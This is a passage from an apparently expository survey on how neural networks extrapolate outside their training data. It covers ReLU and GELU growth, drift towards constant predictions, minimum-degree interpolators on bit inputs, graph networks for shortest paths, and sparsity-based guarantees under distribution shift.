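When p is arbitrary, rejecting whole test sets is no easier than rejecting single inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert any TDS learner into a PQ learner. A TDS learner that rejects has in effect distinguished two samples, which yields a weak test for whether a single input came from p or q. The conversion combines many such tests to divide the domain into regions. In some, the TDS learner accepts, and its predictions are safe to use. Others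 contain almost only test inputs, and the PQ learner rejects those. The rest contain so few test inputs that any prediction will do. PQ learning of halfspaces is believed to be intractable for arbitrary p, so TDS learning of halfspaces is believed to be intractable too.

Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. With those labels, it can estimate the boundary accurately. It then rescales the data so that enough test inputs lie clearly to one side of the boundary, predicts labels for those inputs, and rejects the rest as too close to the boundary.

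## What do neural networks predict beyond their training range?

The training data don't determine the right answer outside their range, but a trained network still returns an output for every input there. That output depends on the architecture and on which of the functions that fit the training data exactly is found by gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. When the inputs are a few numbers, the output usually continues as a straight line or levels off. For images and text, it often moves towards the one fixed answer that would give the lowest average loss on the training data.

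### A parabola fitted on an interval

Suppose a neural network is trained to predict x² from inputs x between −3 and 3. The simplest kind, a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), computes weighted sums of the inputs to each hidden layer, adds a constant (a bias) to each sum, and passes each result through a fixed curve called the *activation function*. The ReLU activation function returns max(0, z). A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer therefore computes a function made of connected straight pieces, with at most one corner per hidden unit. Training moves the corners to where the data curve. Beyond 3 there is no training error to reduce, so the last piece typically continues in a straight line.

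If that piece is tangent to the parabola at x = 3, it follows the line 6x − 9. The gap between target and prediction is then x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², which is 9 at x = 6 and 49 at x = 10.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with 64 hidden units on this problem, using three activation functions. All three networks fitted the parabola closely between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued in straight lines. The sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, and the network that used it levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

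The third activation, GELU, is a smooth variant of ReLU that is common in language models. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and rises on the other, but the trained network grew in both directions, with slopes of about 5.5 on the right and −5.9 on the left. Fitting a symmetric curve generally takes units that rise in each direction, and of the network's 64 units, 34 rose to the right and 30 to the left. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, where the target is 40,000. In a wider test, 14 of 15 trained GELU networks grew on both sides.

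Sigmoid networks level off in general, and so do networks that use tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that such a network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast in each direction, whatever its depth. At large positive or negative inputs, every first-layer unit that depends on the input is almost flat, so the later layers receive almost constant inputs.

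Which of these behaviours gives smaller errors depends on the target. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) reports a test on the slow settlement of ground under a load. Networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations were trained on the first two years and had to predict up to year ten. All three fitted the training data to within about 2 to 3 mm, but over the later years the ReLU network's typical error was 104 mm, against 32 mm for tanh and sigmoid. The tanh and sigmoid predictions had roughly the right shape because settlement eventually levels off, but they levelled off too early.

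### Why ReLU networks straighten so soon

A finite ReLU network has finitely many pieces, so it must become linear eventually. This doesn't tell us whether it does so just outside the data or a million units away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a rate for networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) regime. In this regime the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights, and takes infinitely small training steps. Its training is then equivalent to regression on a fixed, infinite list of features, and it ends at the interpolator with the smallest weights on those features. (For inputs made of bits, the comparable preference is for functions of low degree.)

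Let v be any direction from the origin and t the distance travelled along it. The theorem states that

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t grows,

where the slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. The difference from β_v shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

The 1/t rate comes from how often hidden units switch on or off along a ray from the origin. Each unit switches at most once. With random weights, the share of units that switch between t and t + h is roughly proportional to h/t². Each switch changes some features by an amount proportional to t. The total departure from a straight line over the step is therefore of order h/t, or 1/t per unit of step length.

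Real networks are finite and are trained in finite steps, so Xu and colleagues also measured the effect in experiments. They trained MLPs on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value targets, in over 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings. For each combination they drew 5,000 random directions, collected 100 predictions along each from the edge of the training range outwards, and fitted a straight line to them. In more than 96 per cent of cases the line accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the predictions, so the predictions usually become close to linear almost at the edge of the training data.

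The theorem concerns points far from the origin, but unseen points can also lie closer to the origin than the training data. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found quadratic rather than linear behaviour for test points close to the origin.

### When the straight line is the right one

If the target is itself linear, a ReLU network can continue it correctly at any distance, but only if the training data cover enough directions. A network with one input and no biases shows why. It can only compute

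f(x) = a · max(0, x) + c · max(0, −x).

Suppose the target is βx and all training inputs are positive. The data fix a = β but do not constrain c. The interpolator with the smallest weights has c = 0, so the network predicts 0 for every negative input. A single negative example would fix c at −β and make the network right everywhere.

Xu and colleagues proved that, in the NTK regime, a network can learn a linear target in d dimensions from 2d examples if they consist of d perpendicular vectors and their opposites. With random training data, the network converges to the target as the sample grows if the support of the data distribution has a connected part that meets every direction from the origin. These conditions are stricter than those for ordinary linear regression, which needs only d linearly independent examples.

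Their experimental results were consistent with this. Networks trained on coordinates between −5 and 5, or −10 and 10, extrapolated linear targets well to ranges of 20 and 50. The errors were much larger when the researchers held one coordinate at 0.1 in training or allowed some coordinates only positive values. They connect this to misleading cues in images. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data lack some combinations of features and therefore some directions. The Waterbirds data have the same kind of gap when they include no waterbirds on land.

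Networks can also extrapolate targets made of several straight pieces, such as |x|, if every corner lies inside the training range. Rocha and colleagues give a sawtooth with fifty teeth as a counterexample. A ReLU network can represent it exactly, but training on three teeth gives it no information about the other forty-seven. Even for |x|, Xu and colleagues found that extrapolation succeeded under some training settings and failed under others.

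One way to improve extrapolation on curved targets is to choose an activation that suits them. Xu and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and the activation z² extrapolated quadratic targets well. Four-layer versions did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports better extrapolation of quadratic and cubic targets after replacing only half of the ReLUs with a mixture of z² and z. The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) describes a similar result in the NTK regime, where networks that multiply their features together can extrapolate some non-linear targets.

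Such a choice is an assumption about the target, and it may be impossible to check from the training data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with sin x on the interval from −π to π. A tanh network with five hidden layers fails outside the interval when its input is x. Using sin x and cos x as inputs builds in a periodic continuation, and using powers of x builds in a polynomial one. The training losses are indistinguishable, because a polynomial can match a sine wave on one period. Proofs of numerical extrapolation have to state such an assumption explicitly.

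### Building the non-linear step into a graph network

If an MLP is reliable only for linear steps, a designer can use a *graph neural network* (GNN) to put the non-linear steps elsewhere. A GNN operates on nodes joined by edges. In each round, every node collects a message from each neighbour, combines the messages, and updates its state. An MLP computes the messages, and the designer chooses how to combine them.

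Consider the shortest route from a source to every other node. The classical Bellman–Ford algorithm repeats the update

d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u)],

where d_k(u) is the shortest distance to node u in at most k steps and w(v, u) is the length of the edge. If the GNN combines messages by taking their minimum, its MLP only has to add two numbers, which is linear. If it combines them by summing, as is more common, the MLPs must reproduce the minimum themselves and will fail outside the training range.

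Xu and colleagues tested this by training GNNs on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 5, then evaluating them on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and edge lengths up to 10. GNNs with minimum aggregation extrapolated well and those with summation did not, although the difference was small within the training range. Errors were also high when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense.

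The designer can also put the non-linear step into the input. In a second experiment, the GNN had to predict the next velocities of three bodies moving under gravity. One version received the masses, positions and velocities. The other also received, for each pair of bodies, the quantity

m_v · (x_v − x_u) / |x_v − x_u|³,

where m_v is the mass of body v and x_u and x_v are the two positions. This adds no information, since the network could compute it from the other inputs. But the remaining task is to add up these terms, scale the sum and add the old velocity, which is linear. In training, the bodies were at least 30 metres apart. In one test they were 1 to 20 metres apart, and in another their masses were drawn from a range twice as high. The version with the extra quantity extrapolated better in both.

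For GNNs, Xu and colleagues proved their claim only for a simpler problem, finding the largest number of neighbours of any node. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a proof for shortest paths in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. Their smallest network has five parameters, and fitting eight training graphs of one or two edges is enough to make it carry out the Bellman–Ford update. Larger networks can fit the same graphs in more ways, so the main theorem uses a loss with a penalty on the number of non-zero parameters. With a suitable training set, any network close enough to the minimum of this loss computes shortest paths on graphs of any size, with a relative error proportional to its distance from the minimum.

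The theorem does not show that gradient descent will find such a network. In experiments with a related penalty, on the parameters' absolute values, it did. The average relative error on varied test graphs was 0.6 per cent with the penalty and 28.8 per cent without it. Nerem and colleagues also trained networks to perform two steps of the algorithm and then ran them three times in a row, to obtain six steps on larger random graphs. The average relative errors, in per cent, were:

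| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 6.17 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 2.42 | 0.36 | 8.81 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.83 | 0.35 | 9.51 | 0.41 |

Both networks use minimum aggregation, and their two-step error hardly changes with graph size. The penalty matters more when the network runs repeatedly, because small errors in the learned step accumulate.

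### Drift towards a constant

For images, by contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often move towards the *optimal constant solution* as inputs become less like the training data. This is the output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input. With cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, and with squared error it is the average training label.

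They tested eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. The shifts included blur, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by new customers. To measure a shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The easier it was to tell them apart, the closer the predictions generally were to the constant. The review data are weaker evidence, because the researchers kept only misclassified test reviews to amplify the shift, and a network may well be less confident on misclassified reviews anyway.

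Kang and colleagues' explanation has two parts. First, the weights of a trained layer respond strongly only to the few directions that training inputs occupy. Unfamiliar inputs fit these directions less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. Second, the output that the biases produce on their own is close to the optimal constant. The researchers measured both effects in image networks and proved a version of the first for deep ReLU networks without biases.

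Predictions don't always drift toward the constant. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger internal signals, and its predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when the researchers added speckled noise to photographs of faces in an age-prediction task. The network predicted higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

Where predictions do drift toward a constant, a designer can make that constant a cautious answer. Suppose a system has ten equally common classes, with rewards of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. If a network predicts the reward of each option, its best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. As inputs moved further from the training data, reward-predicting networks abstained more often and received higher rewards than standard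 classifiers, which almost never abstained.

### When each picture applies

Rocha and colleagues restrict the claim of unlimited growth to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They attribute the drift to high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers, and outputs that must form probabilities. This is a useful rule of thumb, but normalisation is not necessary for the drift, since Kang and colleagues saw similar internal trends with and without it. Probability outputs do not guarantee the drift either, because a classifier becomes increasingly certain of one class if the scores behind its probabilities grow linearly.

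The two results are compatible because they concern different ways of leaving the training data. Xu and colleagues follow one direction outwards, while Kang and colleagues mostly study inputs of ordinary size that point in unfamiliar directions. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the output by 100, so even the outputs of the networks in Kang and colleagues' theorem grow linearly along each ray from the origin. The theorem shows that the slope is small along most unfamiliar rays.

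Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, removes most of the effect of an input's distance from the training data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, in the NTK regime, a single such layer anywhere keeps the network's expected output bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. The guarantee depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture, because other weights can fit the data equally well and still give arbitrarily large outputs. In tests on sine, linear and quadratic data, an ordinary ReLU network continued the trend at the edge of the data. Networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off, so they did worse on the linear data, where continuing the trend is correct.

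Pretraining can also produce a plateau. TabPFN is a transformer trained on many synthetic tables. It takes the rows of a new table as input and predicts missing entries without further training. *From Tables to Time* (2025) found that TabPFN's forecasts stay within or close to the range of values in the rows it receives, so it does not continue a rising trend. During pretraining, known and missing entries came from random splits of the same table, so the right answer was usually within the range of the known entries.

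*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) give the same prediction for all queries far enough from the training data. The proof assumes that such a query draws almost equally on every row of the table, so it applies only to very remote queries, and predictions for closer ones can behave differently. *TabularMath* (2026) tested tabular models on 114 mathematical problems, giving them 128 rows each and asking for answers that nearly all lay beyond the training range. On the typical problem, TabPFN v2.5 had a lower squared error than any constant prediction could achieve, but only 7.8 per cent of its answers beyond the range were exactly right. Giving it sixteen times as many rows did not close the gap. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the numbers, solved 72 of the 100 problem families based on school-level word problems, so for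 most of these the rows contained enough information to find the rule.

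## Which rule does a network choose when some bit patterns are withheld?

When the inputs are strings of bits, we can say exactly how some networks extrapolate beyond their training data. Of all the rules that fit the data, training finds the one that relies least on combinations of many bits. Abbe and colleagues found this in a setting they call *generalization on the unseen*, in which the network fits every input outside a withheld region U perfectly, and the only open question is which of the rules that fit it learns. The network's score is its average loss on inputs drawn uniformly from U.

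### Rules as polynomials

Write each bit as +1 or −1. Every function of d such bits is a sum of *monomials*, which are products of distinct bits, each with its own coefficient. (No bit needs to appear twice in a product, because its square is 1.) For example, the majority vote of three voters is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The *degree* of a monomial is the number of bits in it, and the degree of a function is the highest degree among its monomials. The majority function has degree 3.

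The *degree profile* is a finer measure. It lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, from the highest degree down, so the profile of majority is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). We compare profiles in dictionary order, so the lower profile is the one with the smaller entry at the first position where they differ. Any reduction at degree 3 therefore outweighs any increase at lower degrees.

A *vanishing polynomial* equals 0 on every training input. If x₁ is always 1 in training, then 1 − x₁ is a vanishing polynomial. If x₁ and x₂ are never both −1, then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is too. Adding a vanishing polynomial to the target doesn't change its values on the training data, and every interpolator is the target plus a vanishing polynomial. The free term in the waterbird example was a vanishing polynomial.

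The *minimum-degree interpolator* is the interpolator with the lowest degree profile. There is only one, because if two different interpolators shared the lowest profile, their average would also fit the data and have a lower profile. Suppose that x₁ = x₂ throughout training and the target is x₁ + x₂. Then 2x₁ also fits the data and has degree 1, but its profile is higher because its squared coefficients add up to 4, compared with 2 for x₁ + x₂.

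### Three voters

Suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data, and that a network has to learn the majority rule. It sees six of the eight voting patterns. The interpolators are

Maj + (r + t·x₃)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂),

where r and t can be any numbers. Multiplying out gives these coefficients:

| Monomials | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | t − ½ |
| x₁x₂ | r |
| x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ | −t each |
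| x₁ and x₂ | ½ − r each |
| x₃ | ½ + t |
| constant | r |

To minimise the profile, we start at degree 3, where t = ½ removes the only monomial. At degree 2 the squared coefficients then add up to r² + ½, which is smallest for r = 0. The minimum-degree interpolator is therefore

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, this expression equals −1 + 2x₃. It gives +1 if voter 3 votes +1, and −3 if voter 3 votes −1. The true majority is −1 in both cases, so the squared error is 4 either way. The sign of the output here matches voter 3's vote, so it is right half the time.

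A learner that minimised the sum of all squared coefficients, whatever their degree, would favour small outputs rather than low degree. It would pick r = ¼ and t = 0, and so predict 0 for both unseen patterns, with a squared error of only 1.

### Why training favours low degree

Abbe and colleagues proved that three kinds of model learn the minimum-degree interpolator. The most general of these results concerns the *random-features model*,

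f(x) = (1/√N) · Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

a sum over N features with activation function σ. The inner weights wᵢ and biases bᵢ are random numbers with variance 1/d that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights aᵢ. The model approximates a wide network in the NTK regime, and gradient descent from aᵢ = 0 ends at the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared output weights.

Each random feature is itself a function of the d bits, and it contains very little of any high-degree monomial. For a suitable σ, the mean square of its coefficient on a monomial of degree k is of order 1/dᵏ. To give that monomial a coefficient c, the model needs output weights whose squares add up to something of order c²dᵏ. For the three voters, leaving out constant factors, the total cost is

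d³(t − ½)² + d²(r² + 2t²) + terms in lower powers of d.

As d grows, the d³ term forces t towards ½, and the d² term then forces r towards 0. This is the dictionary order of the degree profile, and it arises because the penalties for successive degrees grow further apart.

The theorem holds in the limit where the number of features goes to infinity first, then the number of bits. It requires that the target depend on a fixed number P of bits, that U be defined by patterns of those bits alone, and that σ express every degree up to P strongly enough. The activation z² does not meet the last condition, because its features contain monomials of degree 1 and degree 2 in equal measure. ReLU meets it only in part, because its features contain unusually little of the odd degrees from 3 upwards, so a monomial of degree 3 can be as hard to express as one of degree 4.

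In an experiment with 15 bits, the target was x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆ and x₁ was fixed at 1 in training, so the minimum-degree interpolator was x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆. A model using features with the activation (1 + z)⁶ learned this rule. A model using ReLU features also dropped x₁ from the first product, but it gave x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆ equal coefficients.

The other two theorems are about linear networks, which have layers of weights but no activation function. Their target is the linear function c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + c_d x_d, and one bit x_k is always 1 in training. The data then determine the sum c₀ + c_k, but not c₀ and c_k separately. The minimum-degree interpolator has c₀ + c_k as its constant term and a coefficient of zero on x_k. On the unseen inputs, where x_k = −1, its squared error is 4c_k².

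In a *diagonal* linear network, the coefficient of each bit is a product of L weights, with L at least 2, and the constant is a single parameter. If all parameters start close enough to zero, the loss converges to zero and the coefficient on x_k ends below any tolerance chosen in advance. The proof shows that the constant initially changes much faster than the weights behind x_k, because each of those weights changes in proportion to the product of the others, which are all tiny. By the time those weights could grow, the constant has removed nearly all of the error that would have made them grow. The bound also allows larger starting weights in deeper networks.

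For ordinary two-layer linear networks, the proof uses the fact that the weights attached to x_k receive the same gradients as the first layer's biases, since both multiply a constant 1. It is then enough to show that those biases stay negligible. The output bias learns the constant first, then the two layers of weights learn the other coefficients, after which the loss is too small to change any parameter much. The proof requires a small initialisation, a target that depends on at least one other bit, and a second layer whose initial weights are larger overall than the first layer's weights and biases. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the same result holds for deeper linear networks, and an experiment with four layers was consistent with this.

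Low-degree solutions can arise because they need smaller weights, as in the random-features model, or because the network learns them faster, as in the linear networks. Neither argument covers the networks people use in practice, for which the evidence is experimental.

### Tests on fifteen bits

Abbe and colleagues trained networks on all the seen inputs for three targets on 15 bits, repeating each experiment ten times.

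| Target | Withheld inputs | Minimum-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁ | x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ |
| x₁x₂ | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| Sum of the 15 products of three neighbouring bits on a ring | x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 | Same sum, with x₁x₂x₃ replaced by x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1 |

These interpolators make large errors. For the target with three products, the interpolator gives the exact opposite of the right answer on all the withheld inputs, which make up half of the domain. For x₁x₂, the interpolator gives −3 where the right answer is +1. In the ring, the replacement gives 7 where x₁x₂x₃ is −1.

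A random-features model and a transformer both learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator for all three targets. (A transformer is the architecture behind language models, in which each input position draws on the others through weights called *attention*.) The result for the ring target goes beyond the theorem in one respect, because that target depends on all 15 bits.

Two other networks followed the rule less strictly. One was an MLP with four hidden layers, and the other was a very wide two-layer network with a scaling that lets its hidden features change during training. To measure the departure for x₁x₂, we can write the learned function as

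(1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + α · x₁x₂,

where the *leakage* α is 0 for the minimum-degree interpolator and 1 for the true target. Larger learning rates increased the MLP's leakage, but it stayed below 0.5 at every rate tested.

The networks ranked in the same order on the majority example. With 37 irrelevant bits added and 32,768 random training inputs, the random-features model learned the minimum-degree rule, the transformer learned it with slight leakage, and the other two networks showed considerably more leakage. None of them recovered the true rule, although it is more symmetric than the minimum-degree rule.

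Irrelevant bits affect which rule the transformer learns. When the target was the product of four bits, one of them fixed in training, and there were no other bits, the transformer almost recovered the full product. Adding a few irrelevant bits brought back the minimum-degree rule. The network's architecture can matter too. In one variant of the transformer, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, with no explicit information about position. On 16 bits with the target x₁x₂, this variant's leakage was 0.55 when x₁ was the fixed bit and about zero when x₂ was. Leakage stayed near zero for most other placements of the two bits.

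### When low degree is the right guess

The preference gives the right answer when the target is the minimum-degree interpolator. This would hold for the waterbirds if a network received the body and the background as two bits, because every wrong interpolator contains the product of those bits. It would also hold for the cats and dogs with a red pixel, because x has degree 1 and x ⊕ y has degree 2 in ±1 notation.

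If one or more bits never change in training, the minimum-degree interpolator is the target with those bits set to their training values, so it cannot depend on them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) conclude from this in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* that random-features models fail on every target that depends on a fixed bit. For a model trained on short inputs, the extra places in long inputs are similar to fixed bits.

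Whether a rule is low degree depends on the coordinates. Chen and colleagues prove that if a random-features model receives projections of the inputs, meaning fixed weighted sums of them, it minimises degree in those sums rather than in the original bits. In their example, the target is 4x₁ + 3x₂, and x₂ is always 1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator in the original bits is 4x₁ + 3, which is wrong whenever x₂ = −1. If the model instead receives only the sum u = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the only linear rule in u that fits the data is 5u, which equals the target everywhere. But whoever chose u had to know the ratio of the two coefficients, which can't be determined from the training data because x₂ never varies.

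A network might also find better coordinates by itself. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* assumes a preference for low degree and examines when this preference leads a network to recover the hidden bits that generated its inputs. The paper adds up the degrees of all the steps in a computation. For a single task, computing the hidden bits first never lowers this total. Many tasks can share one decoding step, which lowers the total once the combined reduction in degree across tasks exceeds the square of the number of hidden bits. The paper also proves that recovering the hidden bits can help on unseen patterns.

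The preference for low-degree rules can speed up learning even where it would give a wrong final rule. Abbe and colleagues trained an MLP on the product of 30 bits, starting with inputs that contain at most one −1, then at most two, and so on. At each stage, the lowest-degree rule that fits the data helps the network learn the next one. The network learned the full product this way, but without the staged order it failed even with 100,000 examples. By the last stage, training inputs can come from the whole domain, so the experiment shows more efficient learning, not extrapolation.

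### Correcting the preference

If we know something about the target that the minimum-degree interpolator violates, we can add it to the training objective. The ring target does not change when all the bits move round by the same number of places, but its minimum-degree interpolator does, because it treats x₁, x₂ and x₃ differently from the rest. Abbe and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the transformer's loss,

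E[(f(x) − f(π(x)))²],

where x is a random string of bits and π a random reordering of its positions. The penalty needs no labels, so it can use strings from the unseen region. It reduced the average error from 8.14 to 0.95, and the network recovered most of the x₁x₂x₃ term. An error of about 8 is what the minimum-degree interpolator should produce, since it is off by 8 on one eighth of the inputs.

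The penalty favours symmetry under all reorderings, but only a few, such as rotations of the ring, leave the target unchanged. The target therefore incurs a penalty too, of about 29 by direct calculation, but the minimum-degree interpolator incurs about 38. In this case, an inexact symmetry penalty was enough to favour the right rule over the default one.

Another option is to change the architecture. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, reran these tasks with a *mask*, a grid of numbers added to the attention scores that strengthens attention between chosen positions and weakens it between others. They set the mask by hand to suit each task, then let training adjust it. The table gives the percentage of unseen inputs the network got right, averaged over five runs.

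| Target | Ordinary transformer | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two bits | 0 | 100 |
| Ring of 15 products | 4 | 99 |
| Majority of three | 60 | 100 |

The ordinary transformer's scores fit the minimum-degree account. The minimum-degree interpolator has the wrong sign on every unseen input for the product of two bits, and on half of them for majority. On the target with three products, the mask lowered the loss on unseen inputs from 15.0 to 5.4.

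Control experiments indicate that the mask helped because of its content. Masks with the same number of adjustable entries but random or uniform starting values gave no consistent gain. Ma and colleagues also built the same pattern into the initial values of the weights that compute attention, but the pattern faded during training and accuracy on the product of two bits stayed at 0. They acknowledge that their method assumes someone already knows which bits should interact. The mask supplies information that the training data lack, as the projection does in the example of 4x₁ + 3x₂.

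### Inputs with more than two values

In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) studied inputs that are not limited to bits and can take values such as −1, 0 and 1, or any real number. They proved that random-features models still learn a polynomial of the lowest possible degree if the inner weights and biases are very small. The proof requires the activation function σ to be a polynomial with no zero coefficients, but it works for any polynomial target and a fixed number of inputs. When several interpolators share the lowest degree, the model need not find the simplest. In one experiment it learned a function that depended on an input held fixed in training, although the target ignores that input.

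With inner weights of the usual size, the preference can fail on the easiest target there is. Let the target be the constant 1, with x₁ fixed at 1 in training and at least three possible values for every other input. With σ(z) = (1 + z)², the model converges to

⅖x₁ + ⅗

as the number of features and then the number of inputs go to infinity. At x₁ = −1 it predicts 0.2.

The irrelevant inputs cause this. Each feature contains terms of the form w_j²x_j². For bits, x_j² is always 1, so these terms only add to the constant. For inputs with more values, the terms vary, and the output weights have to cancel them for every j. But the squares w_j² within each feature add up to nearly 1, so output weights that cancel all of these terms must themselves add up to nearly zero. This rules out giving all features the same output weight, which would produce a constant with the smallest weights. A constant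 then needs weights about as large as a multiple of x₁ does, and the solution with the smallest weights uses some of each.

Pushkin and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the activation function, using 15 real-valued inputs and 1,024 features. The table shows the learned coefficient on x₁, which would be 0 for the minimum-degree interpolator.

| Activation | Usual inner weights | Very small inner weights |
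|---|---|---|
| (1 + z)² | 0.374 | 0.001 |
| ReLU | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| ReLU minus 1 | 0.217 | −0.001 |
| Softplus (a smooth ReLU) | 0.208 | −0.001 |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | −0.001 |

Only the sigmoid gave nearly the right constant with the usual weights. ReLU gave the same result in both columns because shrinking its weights and bias shrinks its output by the same factor. The failure also depends on the target. When the target was x₁x₂ and at least one of the two inputs was always 1, the four activations tested (the polynomial was not) came close to x₁ + x₂ − 1.

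The model again learns a polynomial of the lowest degree, even with weights of the usual size, if the n possible input values are encoded as n evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. The values +1 and −1 are the case n = 2. With this encoding, the random weights are complex numbers whose squares average to zero, so cancelling the squared terms no longer rules out the easily fitted constant.

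For transformers the results were mixed. When the target was the constant 1 and the inputs were whole numbers from −2 to 2, the transformer learned the constant. When the target was x₁x₂, with 15 inputs from −1, 0 and 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ always equal to 1, it settled very close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

This has degree 4, although x₁ + x₂ − 1 also fits the data. At a learning rate ten times lower, the coefficients had still not settled after six million steps, but the coefficient on x₁x₂ was also large.

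On these inputs, the degree-4 polynomial equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, a short rule despite its high degree. It is also more accurate on the four unseen combinations of x₁ and x₂, where its average squared error is 1.5, compared with 6.25 for x₁ + x₂ − 1.

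## When do irrelevant features and symmetries extend a rule to unseen inputs?

A network's built-in preference for low-degree rules can be wrong for a given target, but a designer who knows something about the target can state it as an assumption before seeing any data. Two such assumptions, *sparsity* and *symmetry*, determine at least some answers in an unseen region. Sparsity means that the target ignores most input features. Symmetry means that certain transformations of the input leave the answer unchanged or change it in a known way.

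### Rules that use few features

Suppose each input is a list of n features, and call a rule *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of them. Let the target f and the learned rule h both be k-sparse, and let A be the set of features that at least one of them uses. Aaronson and colleagues proved that, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor,

(d + k log n) / ε

training examples are enough for the following guarantee. With high probability, every k-sparse rule h that fits the examples has risk at most ε under every test distribution q that matches p on A, meaning that the features in A have the same joint distribution under both. The remaining features may differ in any way.

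Here d is the VC dimension of the rules available once we have picked k features, which is k + 1 for thresholds on a weighted sum of those features. The term k log n accounts for not knowing which features matter, and it is small. With a million features and k = 10, it is about 138, and doubling the number of features adds only about 7.

The proof has two steps.

1. There are at most nᵏ ways to pick the features. Pooling the rules from all these choices gives a class with VC dimension at most 4d + 10k ln n, so the standard bound for a single distribution ensures R(h; p) ≤ ε.
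2. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. Since p and q match on those, disagreement is equally likely under both, and R(h; q) = R(h; p).

Neither step needs the supports of p and q to overlap. In the cats and dogs example, every test picture has a yellow pixel and so lies in the unseen region. A rule that ignores the pixel still keeps its training accuracy, even though the bound based on the distance between p and q guaranteed nothing in this case.

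Removing the waterbirds on land from the Waterbirds training set gives a similar case if we treat body and background as two ready-made features and set k = 1. The background rule misclassifies the 184 landbirds on water, so only the body rule fits, and A contains only the body. Waterbirds make up about 22 per cent of both the remaining training pictures and the test pictures. The training and test distributions on A are therefore almost identical, even though the training set has no waterbirds on land. When the two distributions differ more, the weight ratio ρ(ε) from the earlier theorem, computed on A alone, determines how many more examples the learner needs.

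### Why the learned rule's features count too

It isn't enough for p and q to match on the features that the target uses, as the cats and dogs example shows. Call the animal x₁ and the pixel x₂, and suppose that cats and dogs are equally common in both distributions, so that p and q match on x₁. The rule x₁ ⊕ x₂ still fits the training data and fails on the test pictures. This rule uses both features, so A contains both. The pair (x₁, x₂) is distributed differently under p and q, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this rule. The class excludes the rule when k = 1 but includes it when k = 2.

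The training and test distributions also have to match on features jointly, not just on each feature separately. Suppose the target is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are fair coins that always agree in training but are independent at test time. Each feature then has the same distribution in training and at test time. The rule x₂ fits all the training data but is wrong on half the test inputs, and a preference for sparse rules cannot exclude it because it is as sparse as the target.

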